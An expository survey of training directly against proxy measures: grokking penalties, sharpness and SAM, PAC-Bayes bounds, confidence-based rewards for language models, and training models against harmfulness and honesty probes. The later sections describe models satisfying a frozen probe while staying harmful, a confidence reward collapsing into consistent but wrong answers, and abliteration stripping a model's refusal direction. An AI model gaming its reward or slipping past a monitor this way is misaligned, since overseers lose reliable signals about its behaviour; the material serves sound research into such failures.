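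The evidence for suppression also needs careful interpretation, because deleting most directions from the gradient restricts learning in general as well as the defect. A control that deleted an equally large, randomly chosen part of the gradient would show whether these particular directions matter, but none of the interventions includes one.

### Why a necessary condition can be a poor target

Xu concludes that movement outside the main directions is necessary for grokking. If this is correct, every network that generalises shows such movement, but it leaves open how many networks show it and never generalise. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) reports that in the original experiments on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold even on operations that the network never learned to generalise. Such a run could meet Xu's early-warning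 criterion, which requires the defect to exceed both ten times its starting level and an absolute value of 20.

In an imaginary set of 100 training runs, 20 generalise, and all 20 show the signal. Another 20 show the signal but don't generalise. A run with the signal therefore has a 50% chance of generalising, compared with 0% for a run without it, so the signal looks very useful. If a term added to the loss then gives every run the signal and changes nothing else, 20 runs still generalise, but a run with the signal now has only a 20% chance of generalising, the same as a run picked at random. The term would have helped only if lacking the signal had been what stopped the other runs from generalising.

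A property can also be necessary at one level and harmful at another. A network whose weights are confined to a few directions may never find the general rule, and a network that is pushed too far may lose what it has learned, as seems to have happened on SCAN. Monitoring the defect avoids this problem because it doesn't push its value up or down.

### Preventing entropy from falling

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tested whether generalisation requires a change in normalised spectral entropy, a measure much closer to effective dimensionality. It is the logarithm of the activations' effective rank (in the version that squares the singular values), divided by the logarithm of the number of directions. It is 1 when the variance is spread evenly and 0 when one direction carries all of it. On a one-layer transformer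 with 128 directions, entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start of training (an effective rank of about 44) to an average of 0.609 when the network generalised (an effective rank of about 19).

Truong and colleagues treat an entropy of 0.609 as a threshold that networks cross before they generalise. But this value is an average over ten seeds, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Entropy fell steadily during training, so the run that generalised at 0.654 did so before reaching 0.609.

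The intervention blended each training example's activations (90%) with another example's (10%) before computing the loss. All ten networks still generalised, but on average 5,020 steps later than the ten ordinary ones, which took about 14,360 steps (one-sided p = 0.044). A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, so this result alone is fragile. A further experiment with 30 seeds used the same blending and forced the weight norm to follow its ordinary course. Two runs failed to generalise, and the others took 8,304 steps longer than the ordinary runs (p = 0.00005). The delay is therefore probably real, and changes in weight norm do not explain it.

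It is less clear whether entropy explains the delay. Blending each example with an unrelated one shrinks the variance in every direction by about the same factor (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so each direction's share of the variance stays the same, and so does the entropy. Entropy stayed higher because the network trained differently on blended activations, and that difference could have delayed generalisation in other ways. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that blending may have side effects on the gradients and the optimiser, so they call their evidence interventional instead of causal.

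Truong and colleagues also trained an MLP on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell to 0.15, far below the transformer's, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A team choosing between the two models by low entropy would pick the MLP. Truong and colleagues take this as evidence that a fall in entropy is not sufficient for generalisation. The MLP may equally have needed more training, since Kazanskii's unpenalised MLPs took at least 250,000 steps to generalise on a similar task, long after their dimensionality had halved.

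### Rewarding the right structure

Neither dimensionality nor entropy depends on which structure the activations have. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, added a loss term that does. It is a contrastive term, which pulls the activations of examples in the same group together and pushes different groups apart. Howe trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 and changed only the grouping:

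| Grouping | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| No contrastive term | 10 of 10 |
| Same value of *a* + *b* | 22 of 30 |
| Same value of *a* − *b* | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups of the same sizes | 0 of 20 |

The random groups serve as a control because the term has the same form and strengths in each case, so the difference must come from what the groups contain. Grouping by subtraction did not prevent generalisation. Howe's explanation is that addition and subtraction need the same sines and cosines of *a* and *b* and differ only in how they combine them. In a companion experiment, only 1 run in 15 generalised when the groups were based on the size of the numbers, which those sines and cosines cannot express.

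Even with the correct grouping, adding the term had mixed results. At full strength, one network generalised after 2,000 epochs, while the same seed without the term took 5,500. But 8 of the 30 runs with the term failed to generalise in time, while all the ordinary runs succeeded. At the two higher strengths, 6 of 20 runs stalled.

Howe traced the stalls to a side effect of the contrastive term, which had raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. When Howe imposed the same rise on ordinary training, none of 15 runs generalised. The logits became so large that the network was almost completely certain of its answers, and learning stopped. Howe tested two remedies, fading the contrastive term out by epoch 10,000 and holding the norm to the course it had taken in an ordinary run. Across both remedies and both strengths, none of 40 runs stalled. The improvement is statistically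 significant only when the runs are pooled, because each remedy at a given strength prevented just a few stalls.

Clamping the norm at a constant 45 worked best, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times. These runs also kept the contrastive term. Earlier work that Howe cites found that clamping the norm alone changes how long grokking takes, so the grouping may not account for all of the speed-up.

### Cause and scale

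GeomDR's speed-up shows that the penalty affects when a network generalises. This could be because low dimensionality causes generalisation, or because the penalty acts on a cause of both, for instance by making a memorised lookup table harder to maintain. Kazanskii favours the second kind of explanation and doesn't claim that dimensionality is the only mechanism. A useful control would be an equally strong penalty on arbitrary directions, similar to Howe's random groups.

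*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tested the role of weight rank by capping the rank of a weight matrix throughout training. One can impose such a cap by writing the matrix as a product of two thinner ones. This factorisation may itself alter training, so the study compared each cap with a product of full rank. The results suggest that compression is a sign of grokking, not its cause. Truong's single-author audit also supports this view, since much of the fall in effective rank came after test accuracy had risen. Neither result contradicts the speed-up from GeomDR, because both concern weights and GeomDR acts on activations. But they make it risky to assume that a penalty works by changing the measure that inspired it.

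All these experiments used small networks on synthetic tasks. The largest, Xu's SCAN model, has about 1.5 million parameters. Modular addition also suits a penalty on dimensions unusually well, because its general solution is compact. In self-supervised image models, the same penalty would push towards the collapse that RankMe was built to detect. Even within modular addition, doubling a transformer's width turned a helpful penalty into a harmful one. The numerical settings are therefore unlikely to carry over to larger models. Howe's control is easier to reuse. On any labelled task, researchers can compare a structured loss term with one that has the same form and strength but uses random groups.

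## Training for flatness and training on a generalisation bound

Researchers have tried the grokking penalties only on small networks, but they have trained much larger image models for low sharpness. Many of these models did better on new images, although it is far from clear that lower sharpness was the reason. A generalisation bound differs from sharpness as a training target because it is an upper limit on the error on new data, and the limit stays valid however far training lowers it.

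### Two definitions of sharpness

Near a minimum of the training loss, some changes to the weights raise the loss steeply and others barely raise it. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives the curvature in each direction. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction and is a common definition of sharpness.

Another definition is the largest rise in the loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights. At a minimum, the two are closely related:

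$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{train}}(\theta+\epsilon) - L_{\text{train}}(\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}.$$

With a radius of 0.05, the loss can rise by about 0.03 when $\lambda_{\max}$ is 24 and by about 0.001 when it is 1. Away from a minimum, the slope of the loss matters more than its curvature, so the two definitions can disagree.

The usual argument for flatness is that the loss on new data resembles a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A network at the bottom of a wide valley would still have a low loss after the shift, while one in a narrow valley might not.

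### Rescaling the layers

The ReLU activation keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) use this to change a network's sharpness without changing what it computes. Multiplying the first layer's weights in a two-layer ReLU network by 10 and dividing the second layer's by 10 leaves every output, and therefore generalisation, unchanged. But the second layer's block of the Hessian grows 100-fold, and the first layer's shrinks 100-fold.

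The smallest possible example has one weight in each of two layers and a single training example, with input 1 and correct output 1. For positive weights, the squared loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, so the pairs $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both fit perfectly. At any such minimum, the curvature along $w_2$ is $2w_1^2$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ is $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. From the first pair to the second, the curvature along $w_2$ rises from 2 to 200 and $\lambda_{\max}$ rises from 4 to about 200. The value under the other definition changes just as much. Within a distance of 0.1, the loss can rise to only about 0.02 from the first pair but to about 1 from the second, because a change of 0.1 can reduce $w_2$ to zero.

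Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness cannot explain generalisation unless one also specifies how the network is parametrised. The reverse operation is a concern when training against sharpness, even if ordinary training would probably never produce such lopsided weights. A network that starts with weights of 10 and 0.1 can lower its $\lambda_{\max}$ from 200 to 4 just by rebalancing its layers, without generalising any better.

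Adaptive sharpness avoids this problem by measuring changes to each weight relative to that weight's size. But once a classification network gets every training example right, scaling up its logits still pushes both the loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any answer.

### One step of sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is the best-known method of training for flatness. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replace the training loss with the worst loss within a radius $\rho$. Finding the exact worst point at every step would be too slow, so they approximate it. SAM computes the gradient *g* on a batch of examples, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill along it, and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and takes an ordinary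 step with the second gradient:

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

A single weight in a valley of curvature *c*, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}cw^2$, shows why this favours flat regions. Let $\eta$ and $\rho$ both be 0.05. With a curvature of 24, ordinary gradient descent settles at the bottom. SAM can't, because the gradient it uses never shrinks below 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, so it ends up jumping between points about 0.075 on either side. With a curvature of 1, SAM settles to within about 0.001 of the bottom. A real network can move in many other directions, so it may leave the narrow valley for a wider one.

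Foret and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary training on image networks that were already strong. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Network and dataset | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 200 epochs | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet, 200 epochs | 20.3% | 18.5% |

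A SAM step needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step. SAM still does better when given the same total computation, since ResNet-152 reached an error of 19.2% after 100 epochs with SAM. The gains were much larger when training labels were wrong. When Foret and colleagues corrupted 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, SAM raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 26.2% to 77.9%.

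SAM also reduced sharpness. In a WideResNet without batch normalisation, $\lambda_{\max}$ was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. Sharpness and test error both fell, but this doesn't establish that one fell because of the other.

The theoretical case for SAM starts from a bound. With high probability over the choice of training set,

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{train}}(\theta+\epsilon) + h\!\left(\lVert\theta\rVert^2/\rho^2\right),$$

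where *h* is an increasing function. Foret and colleagues then replaced *h* with ordinary weight decay, because its exact form depends heavily on the details of the proof. After that change, the value SAM minimises is no longer a limit on the error on new data. They also found that SAM works better when it looks for a separate worst point for each small group of examples, whereas the theorem uses one for the whole training set. The most successful version of SAM is therefore some distance from the theory behind it.

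### Lower sharpness without better generalisation

If SAM improves generalisation by lowering $\lambda_{\max}$, other ways of lowering it should improve generalisation too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, looked for cases where lowering it doesn't help. In most of their experiments, they trained VGG-11, an 11-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, until it got 99% of the training images right.

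With batches of 100 images, a larger SAM radius lowered $\lambda_{\max}$ and raised test accuracy, as expected. With batches of 5,000, a larger radius still lowered $\lambda_{\max}$, but test accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly. Large-batch training tends to keep $\lambda_{\max}$ near $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so a tenfold increase in $\eta$ makes $\lambda_{\max}$ about ten times smaller. Beyond some point, however, larger learning rates no longer improved accuracy. Some small-batch and large-batch runs ended with about the same $\lambda_{\max}$, but the small-batch runs were much more accurate.

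Kaur and colleagues also lowered $\lambda_{\max}$ by raising the batch size and learning rate together, and accuracy hardly changed. On a small network trained on FashionMNIST, raising the dropout rate kept lowering $\lambda_{\max}$, but accuracy improved only up to a rate of about 20%. The dropout result is the weakest of these, because switching off most of a network's neurons during training can reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to curvature.

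The result for SAM is harder to dismiss because SAM is designed to reduce sharpness, but the result depends on the architecture. When Kaur and colleagues added batch normalisation to VGG-11, SAM helped with batches of 5,000 as well, though they tried only one random seed. They also tested only one definition of sharpness, and they say their findings may not hold for others.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness, which the rescaling argument does not affect, on larger and newer models. They computed it with and without normalised logits to deal with the remaining loophole. They checked whether sharpness correlated with test error, and also whether a weaker claim held, that the flattest models generalise well.

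The experiments supported neither. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings, sharpness did not predict which had the lowest error on ImageNet. On altered test sets, such as sketches, the flatter models did consistently worse. Fifty copies of the language model BERT were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with only the random seed differing. Their errors on one especially tricky test set ranged from 45% to 95%, yet no correlation with sharpness exceeded 0.04.

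Training of large models often stops well short of a minimum, and sharpness measured at that point partly reflects the slope of the loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness correlated well with test error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation. Across all the ResNets, the rank correlation between the two (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the sharpness measure. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68. Sharpness correlated more reliably with the learning rate than with test error. This may explain the mixed results, because a high learning rate helps when a ResNet learns from scratch but can damage the useful features of a pretrained model.

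Even in a very simple model, the right definition of sharpness depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, the average rise in loss under random changes to the weights gives the sum of the absolute coefficients, while the worst-case rise gives the largest one. The coefficients (1, 0, 0) have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have a sum of 1.5 and a maximum of 0.5. The first model is therefore flatter by the average measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The average is the better guide to generalisation when only a few inputs matter, and the worst case is better when they all matter about equally.

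### When the flattest networks memorise

The rescaling argument shows that a sharp network can generalise, but it leaves open whether a network as flat as possible must do so. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, answered this for small two-layer ReLU networks. They trained the networks on 100 examples, each a string of 30 values of +1 or −1, labelled with the product of the first two values. They measured sharpness as the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues), which reflects the average rise in loss under small random changes to the weights.

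The answer depends on seemingly minor details, such as whether each neuron adds a trainable constant, called a bias, to its input.

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Does SAM find one that generalises? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

With biases, a network can give each training example its own neuron. The inputs are corners of a cube, and with the right bias, a plane can separate any one corner from the rest, so each neuron responds only to its own example. The network then fits all 100 training examples and outputs 0 for the other billion or so possible strings. Without a bias, the plane has to pass through the centre of the cube, so each neuron responds to about half of all inputs and can't single out one example.

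The memorising network is exactly as flat as one that has learned the rule. Wen and colleagues show that for networks that fit the training data exactly, the trace is an average of squared gradients of the output. Their lower bound implies that the smallest possible trace with *d* input values is $4\sqrt{d+1}$, or about 22.3 for *d* = 30. The memorising network reaches this minimum, as does a network with four active neurons that computes the correct product for every string. Training for lower sharpness therefore can't separate them.

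A clear Goodhart effect appeared when Wen and colleagues trained the network with biases. SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but that solution generalised much worse, and its accuracy on new strings began to decline after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalisation, flat memorising networks also exist, but SAM did not converge to them and generalised almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to the right solution, and Wen and colleagues do not identify what it was.

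A proof first posted in November 2025 reaches a similar conclusion without neural networks. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, study convex losses, which have the shape of a single bowl. They use a very strict notion of flatness, under which the loss is exactly zero everywhere within a radius *a* of the solution. In their construction, each of *n* examples *z* is a string of $2^n$ random bits, and the loss is

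$$f(w,z)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i z_i w_i^2 + w_0^2}\;-a\Big]_+^2,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. A weight $w_i$ can therefore raise the loss only on examples whose *i*-th bit is 1.

With ten examples there are 1,024 bits, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is 0 in all ten. Setting the weight for that bit to 1 and the others to 0 gives zero training loss, and changing the weights by up to *a* keeps it at zero. But the bit is 1 in half of new examples, so with *a* = 0.25 the average loss on them is about 0.14. If instead $w_0$ = *a* and all other weights are 0, the loss is zero on every possible example. This solution is sharp, because any increase in $w_0$ raises the loss.

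Some of the flat solutions in this problem generalise well, so a sensible algorithm might have found one of them. Schliserman and colleagues therefore built a related problem in which an algorithm that uses the exact worst point at every step converges to a flat solution with a large error on new data. They also prove that SAM, which only approximates the worst point, can fail in two ways. In one problem, it converges to a sharp minimum although a flat one exists. In another, it fits the training data but has a large error on new data. Ordinary gradient descent is known to generalise as well as possible for losses of this type.

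These are worst cases. The number of weights grows exponentially with the number of examples, so 100 examples would require more than $10^{30}$ weights. The failures also depend on the learning rate and radius, and Schliserman and colleagues prove upper bounds in which the extra error shrinks with the square of the radius. The proofs rule out a general theorem that flat solutions generalise, but they don't show that SAM will do badly on photographs.

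There is still a reasonable case for flatness in limited settings. Jiang and colleagues compared 40 measures, and one based on sharpness had the highest correlation with generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues found strong correlations among similarly trained ResNets. For networks without biases, Wen and colleagues proved that every flattest network generalises once the number of examples is roughly proportional to the length of the input. SAM also lowers error on held-out images, whatever the cause, and a team can reasonably use it for that reason. But the low $\lambda_{\max}$ of the resulting network is poor evidence that it generalises, because SAM also produced low values in Kaur and colleagues' large-batch runs, where accuracy did not improve.

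### A bound that holds for every choice

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to networks with random weights. Before seeing the training data, a researcher chooses a prior *P*, which is a probability distribution over weights. Training then produces another distribution *Q*, the posterior, for instance the trained weights plus some Gaussian noise. The network draws fresh weights from *Q* for every prediction. Let $E_{\text{train}}(Q)$ and $E_{\text{new}}(Q)$ be its average error rates on the training data and on new data. If the *n* training examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set,

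$$E_{\text{new}}(Q) \;\le\; E_{\text{train}}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{for all } Q \text{ at once.}$$

Suppose that after training, *Q* has a KL divergence of 5,000 from the prior, with 50,000 training examples and $\delta$ = 0.05. The logarithm is about 9.1, so the square root is $\sqrt{5{,}009/100{,}000}$, or about 0.22. With probability at least 95% over the choice of training set, a network with a training error of 3% then has an error of at most about 25% on new data.

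The words "for all *Q* at once" are what make the bound safe to optimise. They come from an inequality that holds for any function $\varphi$ of the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\varphi] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{\varphi}\big].$$

For the bound, $\varphi$ is $2n$ times the squared difference between a network's error on new data and its training error. Chance enters only through the last term, which involves the prior and not $Q$. Since the researcher fixed the prior before seeing the data, this term is at most $\log(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)$ for all but a fraction $\delta$ of training sets. Whenever the term is within this limit, the bound holds for every posterior, including one that an optimiser found by minimising the bound.

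The KL term penalises searching. If *P* gives equal weight to fifty networks fixed in advance and a team picks one of them, the KL divergence is log 50, or about 3.9, however the team chose. With 10,000 networks it is about 9.2. KL divergence recorded how hard a measure had been optimised in the experiments on reward models, but here it is part of the measure, so harder optimisation raises the bound unless training error falls enough to compensate.

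Flatness also affects the bound. If *P* and *Q* are Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. A network in a flat region can have a larger $\sigma$ without a higher training error. If $\sigma$ doubles, the KL divergence falls from 5,000 to 1,250, and the added term from 0.22 to 0.11. Flatness therefore matters only relative to how far the weights have moved from the prior. Dinh and colleagues also point out that reparametrising a network changes its flatness but not the KL divergence.

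The bound guarantees a limit on a network's true error, but it doesn't guarantee that a network with a lower bound has a lower true error. One network may have a bound of 25% and a true error of 10%, while another has a bound of 30% and a true error of 5%. Both bounds are correct, but a team that minimises the bound will choose the first network, which has the higher true error. The guarantee also no longer holds if someone adjusts the prior after looking at the training data and doesn't account for that adjustment.

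### Tight numbers and what they explain

A bound of 100% or more is called vacuous, because no error rate can exceed it. For a long time, bounds for deep networks were usually vacuous. Those based on the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many different labellings a model can fit, are vacuous when the network has more parameters than training examples. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed bounds based on the size of the weights for networks produced by ordinary training, and these were vacuous too.

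They obtained a non-vacuous bound by making a PAC-Bayes bound the training objective. Their networks had millions of parameters, at least ten times the number of training examples. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls the result a milestone and reports that they used stochastic gradient descent on the MNIST handwritten digits to adjust both the centre of the posterior and the amount of noise. They used Seeger's tighter version of the bound, which would lower the ceiling in the worked example from about 25% to about 17%.

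*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) draws on later extensions of these methods, including bounds with data-dependent priors and non-vacuous bounds at the scale of ImageNet that rely on compressing the network.

Data-dependent priors can make a bound very tight. A team might use 25,000 of its 50,000 examples to choose the prior and compute the bound on the other 25,000. The posterior can then stay close to the prior. If the KL divergence between them is 50, the added term is only about 0.034. If the team does not change the network after choosing the prior, the KL divergence is zero and the term is about 0.013. But the second half of the data has then served only as a test set, so the bound is tight because of the test and does not explain why the network generalises.

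Bounds without such priors can have a similar weakness, because they certify a noisy or compressed network whose properties may differ from those of the network that ordinary training produces. If the aim is only to know the error rate, setting aside labelled examples for testing is often easier. A test on 10,000 fresh examples puts an upper limit on the true error about 1.2 percentage points above the measured error at the same 95% confidence, compared with 22 points in the first example. A PAC-Bayes bound is more useful when labels are too scarce to spare any for testing, although the added term is also larger when *n* is small.

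All these guarantees assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. A bound computed on ImageNet photographs does not limit the error on sketches of the same objects, where Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the flatter versions of CLIP did worse. Testing on held-out ImageNet photographs would not measure that error, so the team would need some labelled sketches.

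## Training language models on their own confidence or on probes

A PAC-Bayes bound remains valid under optimisation because the researcher fixes the prior in advance. A language model's confidence and the score of a probe on its activations have no such guarantee. But both take little compute to measure during training, and researchers have used each as the main training signal for models with billions of parameters.

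### Three ways to reward confidence

When developers use reinforcement learning to train a language model to reason, they usually reward it for reaching the correct final answer, so they need questions with known answers. If they reward the model's confidence instead, they need only the questions.

Suppose the model chooses among *V* options with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_V$. Two measures of its confidence are

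$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v, \qquad S(p) = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\log (V p_v).$$

*H* is the entropy, which is zero when the model is certain, so the reward is −*H*. *S* is self-certainty, the KL divergence of the model's probabilities from equal ones. It is zero when all the options are equally likely and has no upper limit. In a written answer, the options are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the reward is averaged over the tokens in the answer. For majority agreement, which scores whole answers, the model attempts each question several times, and every attempt that ends in the most common final answer gets a reward of 1.

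The table shows how the measures behave on a question with three possible answers. The last column applies when there are enough attempts for A to be the most common answer.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Entropy | Self-certainty | Average agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| 0.8, 0.19, 0.01 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.8 |

All three measures improve from the first row to the second. The rewards are the same whichever answer is correct, but the model's accuracy on this question rises from 50% to 80% if A is correct and falls from 30% to 10% if B is. From the second row to the third, self-certainty doubles although A is no more likely than before, because the formula is highly sensitive to very small probabilities. A model can therefore greatly increase its self-certainty just by ruling out answers it hardly ever gave.

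### How reward and accuracy part

Suppose training rewards majority agreement on 100 such questions, and the probabilities on each question move from the first row to the second, and then until A has a probability of 1. The table compares a model whose most probable answer, A, is correct on 60 questions with one for which A is correct on 30. B is correct on the rest.

| Stage of training | Average reward | Accuracy, favourite correct on 60 | Accuracy, favourite correct on 30 |
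|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 42% | 36% |
| Middle | 0.8 | 52% | 31% |
| End | 1.0 | 60% | 30% |

The first model's accuracy rises by 18 points, although it is never given the correct answers. Its most common answer was already correct on 60% of the questions, and training made it give that answer every time. Its accuracy can't rise above 60% in this calculation, though a real model might do better if practice on some questions helped with others. The second model's accuracy falls while its reward doubles. With these probabilities, training raises accuracy only if the model's most common answer is correct at the start on more than 37.5% of the questions.

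The calculation also treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Such a model could earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question, like the earlier network that outputs 0 for every sum.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao et al., 2025) used a model's self-certainty as the reward, and *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) used majority agreement among the model's answers. Both raised accuracy on mathematics problems without using correct answers in training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) also rewarded majority agreement, but accuracy first rose and later collapsed as the model learned to give consistent answers instead of correct ones.

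Even a lasting gain is hard to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved some Qwen models on mathematics but did little for other model families. So an improvement in one base model doesn't establish that the model's confidence carried useful information. Training with random rewards is an easy control for this, much like Howe's random groups in the grokking experiments.

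### A probe score in the loss

A probe needs labels only for its training examples, and can then score any text the model writes. Researchers have mostly trained language models against probes that detect unwanted properties such as harmfulness or dishonesty. These probes don't measure generalisation in the narrow sense, but they raise the same Goodhart's law problem, and the experiments directly compare frozen probes with refitted ones.

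Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used probe scores as the only signal for changing a model's behaviour. They wanted to make a model harmless, so they started with two that readily comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the internal direction responsible for refusals (abliteration).

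They trained the first probe on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from a public dataset. For the activation *h* of each token in layer 19, a linear probe computes

$$z(h) = w\cdot h + b,$$

and a positive score means "harmful". They also tried a "polytope" of 16 probes on non-linear features of the activations, which flags a token if any of the 16 scores is positive.

At each training step the model writes answers to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the probe scores every token of those answers. With a single probe and *T* tokens, the loss is

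$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ 1+z(h_t)\big) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big).$$

A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, one with a score of −0.4 adds 0.6, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. The second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests. Training changes only a small set of added weights and lasts 50 steps.

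In the frozen version, the probe stays fixed while the model changes. In the continuously updated version, Libon and colleagues train the linear probe for another 2,000 small steps after every change to the model. They reuse the same 1,500 labelled answers but recompute the activations with the changed model. They also tried fitting a new probe from scratch each time, with broadly similar results.

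### Frozen and updated probes

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the models kept complying. To compare the runs, Libon and colleagues chose the checkpoint that was least harmful on one set of prompts, among those that kept at least 95% of the original score on general tests. They then measured harmfulness on 40 other prompts, with a judge model scoring each answer from 0 to 1.

The last two columns of the table give the AUROC of a new linear probe, fitted after training. The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

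| Training signal | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | New probe, Mistral | New probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Frozen polytope | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The loss can fall to zero while the behaviour stays if training shifts all activations equally. Suppose harmful text scores 1 and benign text scores −1. If training shifts every activation so that its score falls by 2, the scores become −1 and −3 and the loss is zero. The scores are still 2 apart, so raising the probe's constant *b* by 2 would separate the two kinds of text as well as before. Libon and colleagues observed much the same thing in the frozen runs, where harmful and benign activations crossed the boundary together and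 stayed separable.

An updated probe moves its boundary along with the activations, so shifting them all uniformly doesn't help the model for long. The updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, at which point their direction was nearly unrelated to the original probe's.

The new probes do about equally well in every row, whether or not the model is still harmful. Their AUROC measures how well the activations distinguish harmful text from benign text when the model reads it, so a separate test of behaviour is needed to measure how often the model writes harmful text.

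Libon and colleagues ran a similar experiment on honesty with Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers. They trained the probes on answers that a model had given either honestly or after being told to deceive. In the test, the model first states its belief and is then pressured to contradict it. An answer counts as honest if it doesn't contradict the stated belief. On 100 prompts, the share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with an updated linear probe, 70% with the non-linear polytope, and 75% with a polytope on the raw activations.

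The honesty gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Libon and colleagues chose the best of up to 30 checkpoints by their score on the same 100 prompts used to measure the gains, and such a score has a standard error of about five points. The improvement is too large for selection to explain all of it. In the dishonesty test, the new probes' AUROC also stayed close to its starting value of 0.99, but on the honesty test's prompts it was only 0.73 even before training.

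### Harmless answers to another question

The probe loss penalises what an answer should avoid but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. For example, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct refuses a request for a bomb-making tutorial, while the probe-trained version explains that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gives a recipe for chicken fajitas. When asked for a script that secretly mines cryptocurrency on someone else's computer, the probe-trained version writes a program that sets some variables but doesn't hijack the computer.

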